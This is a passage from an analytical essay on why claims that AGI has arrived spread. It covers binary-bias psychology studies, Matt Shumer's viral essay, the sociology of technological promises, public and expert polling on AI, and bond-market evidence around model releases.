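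Nguyen's last point affects what the proofs show about AI. People valued the Riemann hypothesis as a test partly because they thought only exceptional ingenuity could settle it. If enough computing power can settle it, the proof is still a milestone for AI, but it is weaker evidence that AI has the kind of ingenuity people had in mind. Critics drew a similar lesson from Deep Blue, although a system that can prove theorems in many fields is far more general than a chess computer.

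The proofs of 2026 also differ in how much they have taught people. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had unpacked that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero. Experts have begun explaining that result to one another, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk in a packed lecture theatre at Cambridge. If mathematicians go on to use ideas mainly from the October proof, later historians may date the change in mathematics to October, even though the more famous theorem was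 proved in November.

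## Why before-and-after claims spread

Historians can take decades to agree on a turning point, but Alberto Romero called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis historic within a day. People announce new eras this early for several reasons. Careful psychology experiments have shown that people tend to see gradual differences as sudden ones, though none of these experiments were about AI. News reports and viral essays often leave out a speaker's caveats, which is easy to show in particular cases but hard to measure overall. Many speakers also benefit from drawing a sharp line between before and after, but this shows less about whether they are right than their critics suppose.

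### Sorting evidence into two piles

People summarizing mixed evidence tend to sort it into two groups, for and against, and compare the groups' sizes. *The Binary Bias* (Fisher and Keil, 2018) tested this habit in six studies with 1,851 participants. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, 605 people each read 17 claims about a topic from one of four areas, such as scientific reports or consumer reviews, and then rated their overall impression. One claim might be that a new medicine made people twice as likely to feel hungry, and another that it made them four times less likely.

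The ratings rose and fell with what Fisher and Keil call an imbalance score, the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, counting weak and strong claims equally. The first claim people read also influenced their ratings. The bias appeared again when people read bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, and when they judged menu prices or factories' carbon emissions. Fisher and Keil suspect that the bias is a shortcut for handling large amounts of information.

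Suppose an AI model scores slightly above the typical person on six tests and far below on four. Someone who only counts wins would put the model ahead by two, although its average may be well below the human one. The same method would rank a model below people if it narrowly lost six tests and won four by a huge margin. Counting wins could therefore lead someone to announce AGI too early or deny it for too long.

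### The lake that froze or did not

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) examines why slow warming leaves so many people unmoved. In the main experiment, 799 people in the United States read about an invented town with cold winters. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen completely each winter. Liu and colleagues generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

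On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. The gap is 0.40 standard deviations, so a random member of the lake group would give a higher rating than a random member of the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. Records from five real lakes produced a similar gap, 7.8 compared with 6.7.

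In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 398 people whether the graph contained a point that departed sharply from the usual pattern. The underlying trend was gradual in every graph, but 73% of the lake group and 56% of the temperature group saw such a point. People who saw one also rated the impact of climate change higher. The apparent jump may have made the change seem more serious, or people who already took climate change seriously may have been more likely to see a jump.

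A statistical model produced much the same error. Temperatures vary from winter to winter, so a slow rise can look like ordinary variation. But a lake either freezes or doesn't, so when mostly frozen winters give way to mostly unfrozen ones, the odds of freezing seem to have changed at a particular date. Liu and colleagues suggest that the illusion may be an inherent feature of yes-or-no data. But their model is weak evidence for this, because it could represent only sudden changes, not gradual ones.

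Neither Fisher and Keil nor Liu and colleagues studied AI. The lake experiment is the closer parallel, because much of what the public hears about AI is a record of passes and failures, such as whether it beat the Go champion or proved a theorem. Steady improvement could look like a jump in such a record. The parallel is imperfect, because a lake really does freeze, while people don't agree on what makes a system AGI. The participants also saw eighty winters at once, whereas people learn about AI one launch at a time, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test data that arrives bit by bit. Researchers could test the parallel by showing some people a curve of AI scores and others a list of passes and failures for the same models.

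Liu and colleagues recommend that journalists and policymakers use the effect, preferably alongside the gradual data. Anyone who wants attention for AI can also use it, with or without that data.

### From a hedged answer to a headline

Engineers see a model improve over months of training and testing, but the public gets all of that improvement on launch day, from a company that needs the new product to sound different from the last one. Interviewers then ask whether this is AGI, which calls for a yes or a no. Even if a careful speaker gives a longer answer, a headline has room for only part of it.

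At the Astra briefing, Brockman hedged several times to reporters, but his one memorable sentence made the headlines. Siegler noticed that Brockman and Altman were already trying to frame the day in hindsight. He doubted that AI would ever have a single moment when everything changed, which he thought "sounds like something that happens in movies". Yet the line under his own headline was "AGI is here! Congrats, everyone!" Somebody who read only the top of the page could have missed that he was being sarcastic and that he corrected "yes" to "yes-ish" in the article.

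These cases show that hedges can disappear, but not how often. Measuring that would require collecting all the coverage of the briefing and comparing each headline with the transcript. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes a worldwide wave of coverage in 2023 about the dangers of AI, citing a 2024 paper by Bareis on how ChatGPT "got hyped into being". Belsunces Gonçalves links the wave to a US Senate hearing and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but places the letter six days after the hearing. The letter came out about eight weeks before the hearing, so this account of what set off the coverage needs some caution.

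### "Something Big Is Happening"

On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, the head of a company that sells an AI writing tool, posted a long essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". He begins by asking readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas. Three weeks later, he writes, "the entire world changed". He thinks AI is now at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

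*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the shorter version that Fortune published the next day, also gives a more gradual account. Shumer writes that AI had been improving steadily for years and that the pace picked up in 2025. He describes the change in 2026 as "not like a light switch" but like noticing that rising water has reached your chest. This image is consistent with his comparison to the pandemic if the water rose slowly and people noticed suddenly. But the pandemic comparison comes first, and most of the discussion was about that.

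Shumer also blurs the line between reports and forecasts. "We're not making predictions," he writes, because people in technology are describing what has already happened in their own jobs. His evidence comes from his own job, where he says he can describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work. But he then predicts that law, finance, medicine and other fields will change in the same way within one to five years.

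The essay spread very quickly. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* counted 33 million views on X early on, and *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) gave a figure of 73 million by the Thursday morning, while warning that X's numbers are not always reliable. A view also doesn't mean that someone read the essay, especially since it is nearly 5,000 words long.

In om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik complained about the essay's writing and said he had needed a dozen attempts to finish it, but that the Covid comparison "really kept me going". Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, thought the essay was good mainly because ordinary readers could digest it, unlike a recent one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress, recommended it on his blog, ma.tt (2026), as the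 post he had wanted to write about "this AI inflection point", although the essay had compared the change to rising water. These are only three readers' impressions, but Malik's is direct evidence that the before-and-after comparison kept at least one reluctant reader going.

Critics attacked the facts, the comparison and the tone. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the post "weaponized hype". Shumer cited METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, without mentioning that they cover only coding and require only a 50% success rate. That rate was poor support for his claim that the finished app is "usually perfect", though models have improved since February. He also ignored another METR study, in which programmers sometimes believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Marcus conceded that something had changed,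 and that people could now leave the newest systems to work with less supervision.

In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón objected that Covid was biological and spread regardless of human institutions, while AI has to get through markets, regulation, purchasing rules and legal liability. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that economic effects follow adoption. The objection is strong, though Covid was less simple than either Shumer or Pavón allows. Infections grew for weeks before most people noticed, and daily life then changed abruptly because governments and employers closed schools and offices. AI has no equivalent of a lockdown order that would change every workplace in the same week.

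Chilson and Frazier (2026), AI enthusiasts at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied to Shumer in *Something big is happening in AI*. They argued that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people and encourage lawmakers to restrict the technology. They still presented AI as a turning point, but a hopeful one, writing that it "could be the greatest democratizing event of all time".

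Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare anyone. A report headlined *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* gives a milder version of his case, in which even a 20% chance of such upheaval would matter. That version would have been easier to defend than the essay, where he writes that he knows the next two to five years will be disorienting, but it would probably have had fewer readers.

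### Promises that others have to act on

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about a technology's future shape money, work and policy in the present. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) summarises a central idea from Mads Borup and colleagues (2006), that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. In 1993, Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough people accept that a technology is coming, companies and governments that ignore it risk falling behind, so even doubters have to respond. Their responses then make the promise look more credible to everyone else.

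Moore's law is a familiar example. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue. He later revised the rate to every two years. Chipmakers came to use the prediction as a schedule. Each company expected its rivals to keep to it, so it had to do the same.

Forecasts of AGI can also be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to build AGI has a reason to spend more on building it first. A capability claim doesn't change the system it describes, so Astra became no more capable when Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. A period claim can be partly self-fulfilling, since schools and employers who believe that the AGI era has begun may reorganise themselves, and life would then change from about that date.

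Belsunces Gonçalves applies these ideas to AGI in a theoretical paper based on selected statements and documents from the field's leaders. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" lasts, according to the paper, because it promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists benefit from this uncertainty because a vague promise can attract many kinds of investor and survive many changes of plan.

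The paper documents the vagueness well, but it has no rule for choosing statements and does not measure their effect. It also treats optimistic claims, warnings, near dates and distant dates all as signs of deep hype, so it is hard to say what would count against the theory. In places it assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, although it reports elsewhere that researchers disagree about this. The declarations of September 2026 are also hard to explain with the theory. If AGI is profitable because it always stays just out of reach, company leaders should not want to announce that it has arrived. Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that superintelligence has replaced AGI as the distant goal, which is consistent with the change in Altman's vocabulary.

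Barkett studied only two essays, both from the autumn of 2024, but in much more detail. They are Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Barkett finds four moves in both.

- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to imagine a doubled human lifespan.
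- AI appears as the next step in history. Altman runs from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the "Intelligence Age".
- Risks get a mention, but they do not alter the conclusion.
- The writer's company seems essential to the future he describes, although he hardly mentions it as a business.

The second move is the most relevant to period claims. Naming an age makes it sound like something that arrives by itself, though particular companies and investors decided to build the technology. Barkett argues that because two rival companies with different cultures produced the same pattern, it probably comes from the position they share. That is plausible, but two essays cannot rule out imitation or the ordinary conventions of writing about the future. Barkett would need to compare them with essays by people who have no AI company, such as Vinge's from 1993. He also says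 that he has no evidence of how readers responded, and that he is not arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

### Who else gains from a sharp line

Sceptics, like AI companies, have something to gain from these claims. They can flatly deny a sharp claim, and journalists seek them out after each new declaration. Marcus wrote that people had been asking him about Shumer's essay all morning. In 2023 he told the US Senate that AGI was not close "despite all of the media hype", which is a clearer message than a list of what the models could and could not yet do.

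Safety campaigners also need clear thresholds, because a demand to stop at a named model is easier to sign, report and enforce than a demand for more caution. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that warnings of human extinction help AI companies by making the technology seem powerful and its makers seem like responsible guardians. Some warnings may have that effect, but the letter asked those companies to pause training more powerful systems.

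Governments can justify large programmes more easily if they are in a race, and a race needs an endpoint, such as AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves points to talk of an "AGI arms race" between the United States and China, and to President Trump's support for the $500 billion Stargate project. Think tanks also have their own aims. Chilson and Frazier ended their criticism of Shumer with a list of policies they favour, including a tax credit for AI training and more school choice. Scholars of hype, who held their first conference in September 2025, also have an interest in there being plenty of it to study.

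### Does having an interest make a claim false?

A critic quoted by Mediaite dismissed Shumer's essay as the work of someone with "a vested interest in spreading AI hype". Shumer does have such an interest, since he runs an AI company and in the essay advises readers to pay for AI subscriptions and follow him on X. But a person can gain from saying something true, as dentists do when they tell patients to have their teeth checked.

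When a speaker has an interest in saying that AGI has arrived, the statement is weaker evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new model meets some definition of AGI. A neutral expert would say it does 90% of the time if that were true and 10% if it were false, so the expert's statement should raise your estimate to 90%. An executive with shares in the company would say it does 90% of the time if that were true and 60% if it were false, so the executive's statement should raise your estimate only to 60%. If the executive were equally likely to say it either way, your estimate should stay at 50%.

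A reader who starts out 50% confident in a claim should not become less confident when an interested speaker makes it, unless interested speakers are more likely to make the claim when it is false. A speaker's interest can therefore make their word worthless as evidence, but it does not normally make it evidence for the opposite. It also has no bearing on evidence that others can check, such as a machine-checked proof or a score from an outside tester. Sceptics, campaigners and governments have interests too, so anyone who rejects every interested speaker will have few sources left.

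Defenders of the companies reply that many of these speakers expected AGI long before there was much money in it. Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines in 1965. Goertzel was promoting AGI when people regarded its supporters as crazy. Shane Legg, who suggested the term around 2002, estimated in 2011 a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He had a stake by then because he had co-founded DeepMind, but it was a young start-up, and Google did not buy it until 2014.

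The reply is good evidence that executives are sincere, and it counts against the idea that they invented the prospect of AGI to raise money. It is much weaker evidence that they are right. People who expected AGI were more likely than others to start companies to build it, and investors later made some of those companies rich. The industry's leaders would therefore include many sincere believers even if AGI were still far away. Legg's 2011 estimate also does not help anyone decide whether Astra met a definition of AGI in September 2026, because it was only a forecast of what might exist by 2028.

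## What the public and experts believe

Most surveys about AI ask whether people use, like or fear it, and only a few ask whether it has already matched or overtaken people. In 2026, the share of Americans who thought so ranged from one in ten to more than half, depending on the question. Nearly all of these surveys were done before September 2026, so they can't show whether Brockman and Huang changed anyone's mind.

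### YouGov's repeated question

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans at least four times how likely it is that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". Respondents can choose a likelihood, "Not sure" or "It already is". *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023), the earliest of the four polls, was conducted in one day with an unusually large sample. YouGov (2024), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) repeated the question each spring.

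| Dates | US sample | "It already is" | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 6% | 57% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 14% | 44% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 13% | 47% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 10% | 44% |

The 2023 row is inferred from the order of the published percentages. The research group AI Impacts lists 6% among the results of three surveys on whether AI is already smarter than humans, which supports this inference.

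The share who said that AI had already overtaken people rose after 2023 but did not keep rising. The later samples have a margin of error of about four points, so the drop from 13% to 10% could easily be due to chance. The share who chose "Not likely at all" changed more clearly, rising from 9% to 14% in the year to 2026. AI models improved a great deal in that year, and the share who used AI tools at least daily rose from 12% to 18%.

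These figures would fit Tesler's remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, since people may have raised their standard as they got used to chatbots. People may also have been impressed by chatbots in 2024 and then noticed their mistakes. The polls don't show which explanation is right, because YouGov did not ask people what they meant by "intelligent".

The question also sets a higher standard than many definitions of AGI. Respondents who think AI exactly equals people cannot choose an answer for that view, and can only give the chance that AI will surpass people. The share who thought AI had reached the human level in 2026 was therefore probably larger than the 10% who chose "It already is".

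### Which people, and at what?

On 16–20 July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. According to *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 33% thought it was better, 29% thought it was worse and 25% thought the two were about the same. So 58% put AI at or above the average person, compared with 10% in April who thought it was already more intelligent than people. New models released between April and July are unlikely to explain a difference that large. The July question set a lower bar by comparing AI with the average person, asked about thinking instead of intelligence, and let people answer that the two were about the same.

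YouGov also asked people to compare AI with different humans. The share who thought AI was better than the average high school student was 27 points higher than the share who thought it was worse. For the average college professor, the gap was only one point. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only public figure on the list whom more people rated above AI (27%) than below it (23%). Fletcher and Khan's complaint that "human-level" does not specify which human applies to opinion polls as much as to laboratory tests.

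Some of the answers reflect respondents' views of other people more than their views of AI. Of the respondents, 52% thought AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 51% thought it was better than Joe Biden. Respondents also favored AI over the average Democrat by 13 points and the average Republican by 15, but over the average person by only four. These margins seem inconsistent, since about two-thirds of American adults identify with one of the two parties. They differ because people in each party had a very low opinion of the other.

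The April poll gives a better idea of what people think AI can do, because YouGov asked about individual tasks. Each person rated a random 15 of 22 tasks, saying how capable AI was "compared to people who do these things professionally" and how capable it would be a decade later.

| Task | AI is worse now | AI is better now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 19% | 47% | 45% |
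| Creating software | 24% | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 39% | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 38% | 22% | 31% |
| Writing novels | 51% | 13% | 17% |
| Driving cars | 54% | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 52% | 12% | 14% |

Americans appear to think AI's abilities are uneven. More of them rate AI above professional translators and programmers than below them, while about half rate it below professional drivers, novelists and managers.

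The ten-year forecasts in the last column are more surprising. No majority expected AI to be better than professionals at any of the 22 tasks in ten years' time, and for most tasks the share who expected this was within five points of the share who said AI was better already. The largest increase was nine points, for medical diagnosis. Together, the answers suggest that respondents think AI has already made most of its progress.

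### Older polls that mention AGI

*What does the public think about AI* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports an online poll in which the research company Public First asked 2,052 US adults about AGI by name on 8–19 March 2023. According to the report's summary, 28% believed that human-level AGI had already happened. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig published the same view almost seven months later, and OpenAI released GPT-4 only partway through the polling.

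The report gives 28% in its summary but 21% in its main text. The period in which the typical respondent expected AGI also differs, from 2023–2029 in the summary to 2030–2039 in the main text. The report does not print the question. A cautious reading supports only the conclusion that between a fifth and just over a quarter of Americans thought AGI existed in the spring of 2023.

Other answers from the poll help explain why so many did. When the pollsters asked what would put an AI on a level with human intelligence, the most popular answer, chosen by 47%, was holding a conversation with a person. ChatGPT had been doing that for four months, and a third of the sample had used it. Creativity came next with 43%, then discovering a new scientific idea with 40%. Only 12% thought an AI could never be as smart as a human. By these standards, a person could reasonably call the chatbots of 2023 AGI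 without knowing the arguments among researchers.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In May–July 2023, researchers asked 1,099 US adults to guess "how many years from now" various kinds of AI would exist. People could enter a number, or answer that it had already happened or never would. The median answer was two years for the first AGI, which would have put it in mid-2025, and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

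Nearly every published definition puts AGI at roughly human level or above, so it makes little sense to expect it three years before human-level AI. Anthis and colleagues defined "robots/AIs" and "large language models" for their participants but not AGI. Many participants had probably never heard the term and took it to mean something less impressive than "human-level". The medians for human-level AI and superintelligence were probably equal because "five years" was a convenient way of saying "fairly soon", though it's possible that people expected an intelligence explosion.

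AI Impacts thinks such short dates are misleading. It points out that people do not seem to expect AI to transform the world soon when asked open-ended questions, that they rank many other issues above it, and that most do not expect a machine to take their own job in the near future. People who expected human-level AI in five years would presumably answer differently. It also found that estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100 depend heavily on how the pollster asks, with a median of 1% in one survey and 15% in another.

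A Swedish survey found almost the opposite. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society*, invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between 24 June and 21 October 2024, and 1,026 did. They asked whether AI development would lead to computers or robots that can "perform all types of jobs as well ...". Of the 938 people who gave usable answers, 71.6% thought it never would.

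Swedes may well be more sceptical than Americans, but three features of the surveys would have pushed the results apart anyway:

- The Swedish question covered all types of jobs, including physical ones such as plumbing, while the American one used an undefined technical term.
- The Swedish survey had no answer for people who thought such machines already existed, and none for people who were unsure.
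- Anthis and colleagues left out everyone who answered "never" when they calculated their medians. If Fors Connolly and colleagues had done the same, the typical Swedish answer would have been 11–15 years.

In the Swedish survey, more people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job as well as a person (28.4%). This suggests that many respondents reacted to each description separately instead of drawing on a single view of the future, although the answers can be consistent, since a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still be worse at some manual jobs, such as hairdressing.

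Anthis and colleagues' main survey shows how much a "not sure" option can matter. It asked 1,169 US adults in April–May 2023 about AI sentience, the capacity for feelings such as happiness and suffering. When people had to give a number of years or choose "already" or "never", 10% answered that AI would never be sentient. When the same people could answer yes, no or not sure, 23.8% said that AI could never be sentient and 38% were not sure. Many of those who gave a number of years must therefore have had no firm opinion.

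Public First has since repeated its American poll. Its *What does the public* reports that 55% expected AI to be as intelligent as people before 2040, compared with 56% the year before. Like YouGov's series, this suggests that opinion was stable while the technology changed rapidly.

### Polls after the September declarations

At least four national polls about AI came out in the United States in the five weeks after Huang's post. Their headline results were about harm, trust and the speed of development. None covered whether AGI had arrived or AI had matched people, so they don't show whether the declarations persuaded anyone.

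CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

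There is no evidence connecting these worries with the announcement of an AGI era. Quinnipiac introduces its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which are at least as likely a cause. Much of the worry is also older than Astra. YouGov (2026) found 65% saying that AI was advancing too quickly on 29 May–1 June, three months before Astra. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported on 8 October that 64% held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The pollsters and their questions differ, so the two figures do not establish a trend, but they show no sign of a jump in September.

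Quinnipiac's polling allows a better comparison because it also ran an AI poll in March, before the summer's declarations. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% thought it would do more good than harm. Quinnipiac describes these results as little changed from March.

In the same poll, 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, and 45% had none. This distrust might limit how much an executive's announcement that AGI is here changes public opinion, though nobody has tested this for Brockman or Huang.

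A pollster could find out fairly cheaply whether opinion has changed since the spring by repeating YouGov's April question word for word. If the share choosing "It already is" had risen well above 10%, that would show a change, but not whether the declarations, the November proofs or people's own experience with newer models caused it.

### How wording moves the experts' dates

AI researchers know what the terms mean, but the wording of a question affects their answers too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known example, from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Fors Connolly and colleagues summarise its two most relevant results.

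The researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task, in both quality and cost, by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When asked when all occupations would be "fully automatable", they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The 69-year gap between the two dates is surprising, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption should not explain the gap, since the second question also asks whether automation would be possible, not whether employers would have adopted it. The word "occupations" may make researchers think of particular people, such as nurses and judges, whose work is hard to break into a list of tasks. Some may also have thought about adoption despite the wording.

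Dupont and colleagues cite an earlier expert survey with a median date of 2059 for human-level AGI. After a year of progress, the median was 2047, 12 years sooner, and commentators treated that shift as important news about AI. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date later by almost six times as many years. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their question about jobs made Swedes more sceptical in the same way.

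Forecasts also depend on who answers. In April 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2031, compared with the researchers' 2047. The two forecasts differ in both respondents and milestone, because Metaculus users are volunteers who choose to forecast AI, and their question requires a system to pass four specific tests.

More recent expert forecasts still put AGI decades away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a poll that the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in April and May 2026. The poll asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

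Those dates, more than twenty years away, are for a stricter test than some definitions of AGI require, so someone could answer 2050 and still agree with Chen and colleagues that AGI already exists. The 90th percentile is the "Expert" level in *Levels of AGI*, one step above the "Competent" level that Morris and colleagues thought fitted most earlier ideas of AGI. The word "every" also makes the date depend on AI's weakest ability, so a single occupation that AI is slow to master could delay it by decades.

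The institute also asked people to assume that the milestone would be reached this century. Its medians would be later if they allowed for the chance that it is reached after 2100 or never, just as Anthis and colleagues' medians would have been later with the "never" answers included. But the panel answered before Astra, the November proofs and the AI Futures Project's forecast of AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027, so some members would probably choose earlier dates today.

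### Where Anthropic's staff and the public differ

In *The AI expectations gap*, published on 16 October 2026, Anthropic compared its employees' views with those of the American public. It polled both groups in August, before Astra. They largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would do next. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

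The result is some evidence against the common explanation that the public and the industry disagree because outsiders have not seen what the latest models can do. If both groups describe the present in much the same way, they must disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve. YouGov's task-by-task poll fits this account, since Americans expected AI to be only slightly better in a decade than it was in April.

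Anthropic's employees have watched the company develop several generations of models, so they have better evidence about the pace of improvement. But they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, many of them stand to gain financially from it, and those who answered the survey may have been the most enthusiastic about AI. Their 91% figure is therefore good evidence of what people at a leading laboratory believe, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

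The forecast gained some support in November, when Anthropic's model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many people would rank the proof with work that wins a Nobel Prize, although it raises the same doubts that the judges of Marcus and Brundage's bet would face. Americans who said in August that AI would not make such a discovery by 2030 now have a reason to reconsider, and they can do so without deciding whether Claude is AGI.

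## What investors do with claims about AGI

Investors can lose a lot of money if they are wrong about AGI, unlike people who answer a poll, so share and bond prices should contain some information about what investors expect. That information is hard to extract because prices also depend on profits, competitors, central banks and wars.

### How a belief enters a price

Suppose a company would be worth 100 without AGI and 1,000 with it. To an investor who gives AGI a 10% chance, the company is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190. At a 20% chance, it is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 280. The value rises by 47% although the company has sold nothing more and the investor still thinks AGI probably won't happen.

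The price moves only when investors change their beliefs. If they gave AGI a 20% chance before an executive's announcement and still do afterwards, the price stays at 280. A flat price could therefore mean that investors didn't believe the executive or that they learned nothing new from the announcement.

The example leaves out timing. If AGI would make the company worth 1,000 only in ten years, and investors want a return of 10% a year, that 1,000 is worth about 386 today. The company's price is then 129 at a 10% chance of AGI and 157 at a 20% chance, so doubling the chance raises the price by 22%.

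It also assumes that this company captures the gains. If it is one of three rivals equally likely to capture them all, and the losers end up worthless, each is worth 333 on average with AGI, and the price goes from 123 to 147. Customers could instead get much of the gain through lower prices. A company whose product AGI would replace might be worth 100 without AGI and 20 with it, so the same change in belief would lower its price from 92 to 84.

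### The interest-rate argument

Investors who buy or sell government bonds don't have to pick a winner. In an argument first posted in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish said that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill everyone. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow against their future income, while those who expect to die have little reason to save at all. Lenders become scarcer in both cases, which should push rates up.

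A simple textbook formula shows the size of the effect:

r ≈ ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. The parameter θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% a year adds six percentage points to the interest rate. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds one point.

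Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The argument doesn't establish which is true, so it gives people who already think investors are wrong about AI little reason to doubt their view.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents the objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring more of the goods people already buy, or goods that do not exist yet. Somebody who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing might save more to afford it, which would lower interest rates. Uncertainty also lowers them, because people who can't tell whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save as a precaution.

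*Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street* (Veiga, 2026) reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.20% at the start of 2026 to 4.77% on the day of Astra's launch. A yield is the return a buyer gets by holding a bond until it matures. The rise is weak evidence of a growing belief in AGI, because yields include expected inflation, which a war with Iran had pushed up through the price of oil. Two-year yields rose more, from 3.50% to 4.34%, which fits an expected rise in the central bank's rates better than a distant economic boom.

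### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, look at changes in yields around particular pieces of AI news. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Their method has four main steps:

1. Track the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, then repeat with 30 days on each side.
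2. Use a regression to allow for overlapping periods, since 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025.
3. Replace the real dates with random ones from the same years, 5,000 times, to find out how often chance produces an equally large movement.
4. Split the releases according to whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date for the first general AI system earlier (17 releases) or later (13).

Bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the 15-day result had a p-value of 0.039, meaning random dates would produce a result as extreme about 4% of the time. The 30-day result was weaker, with a p-value of 0.13. For the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, the p-values were 0.007 over 15 days and 0.04 over 30 days. The other 13 releases had no statistically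 significant effect.

On the simplest reading of the interest-rate argument, good news about AI should have raised yields. Andrews and Farboodi had already found that yields fell, in an earlier version of their paper that covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced that version and answered the question in the title with "No".

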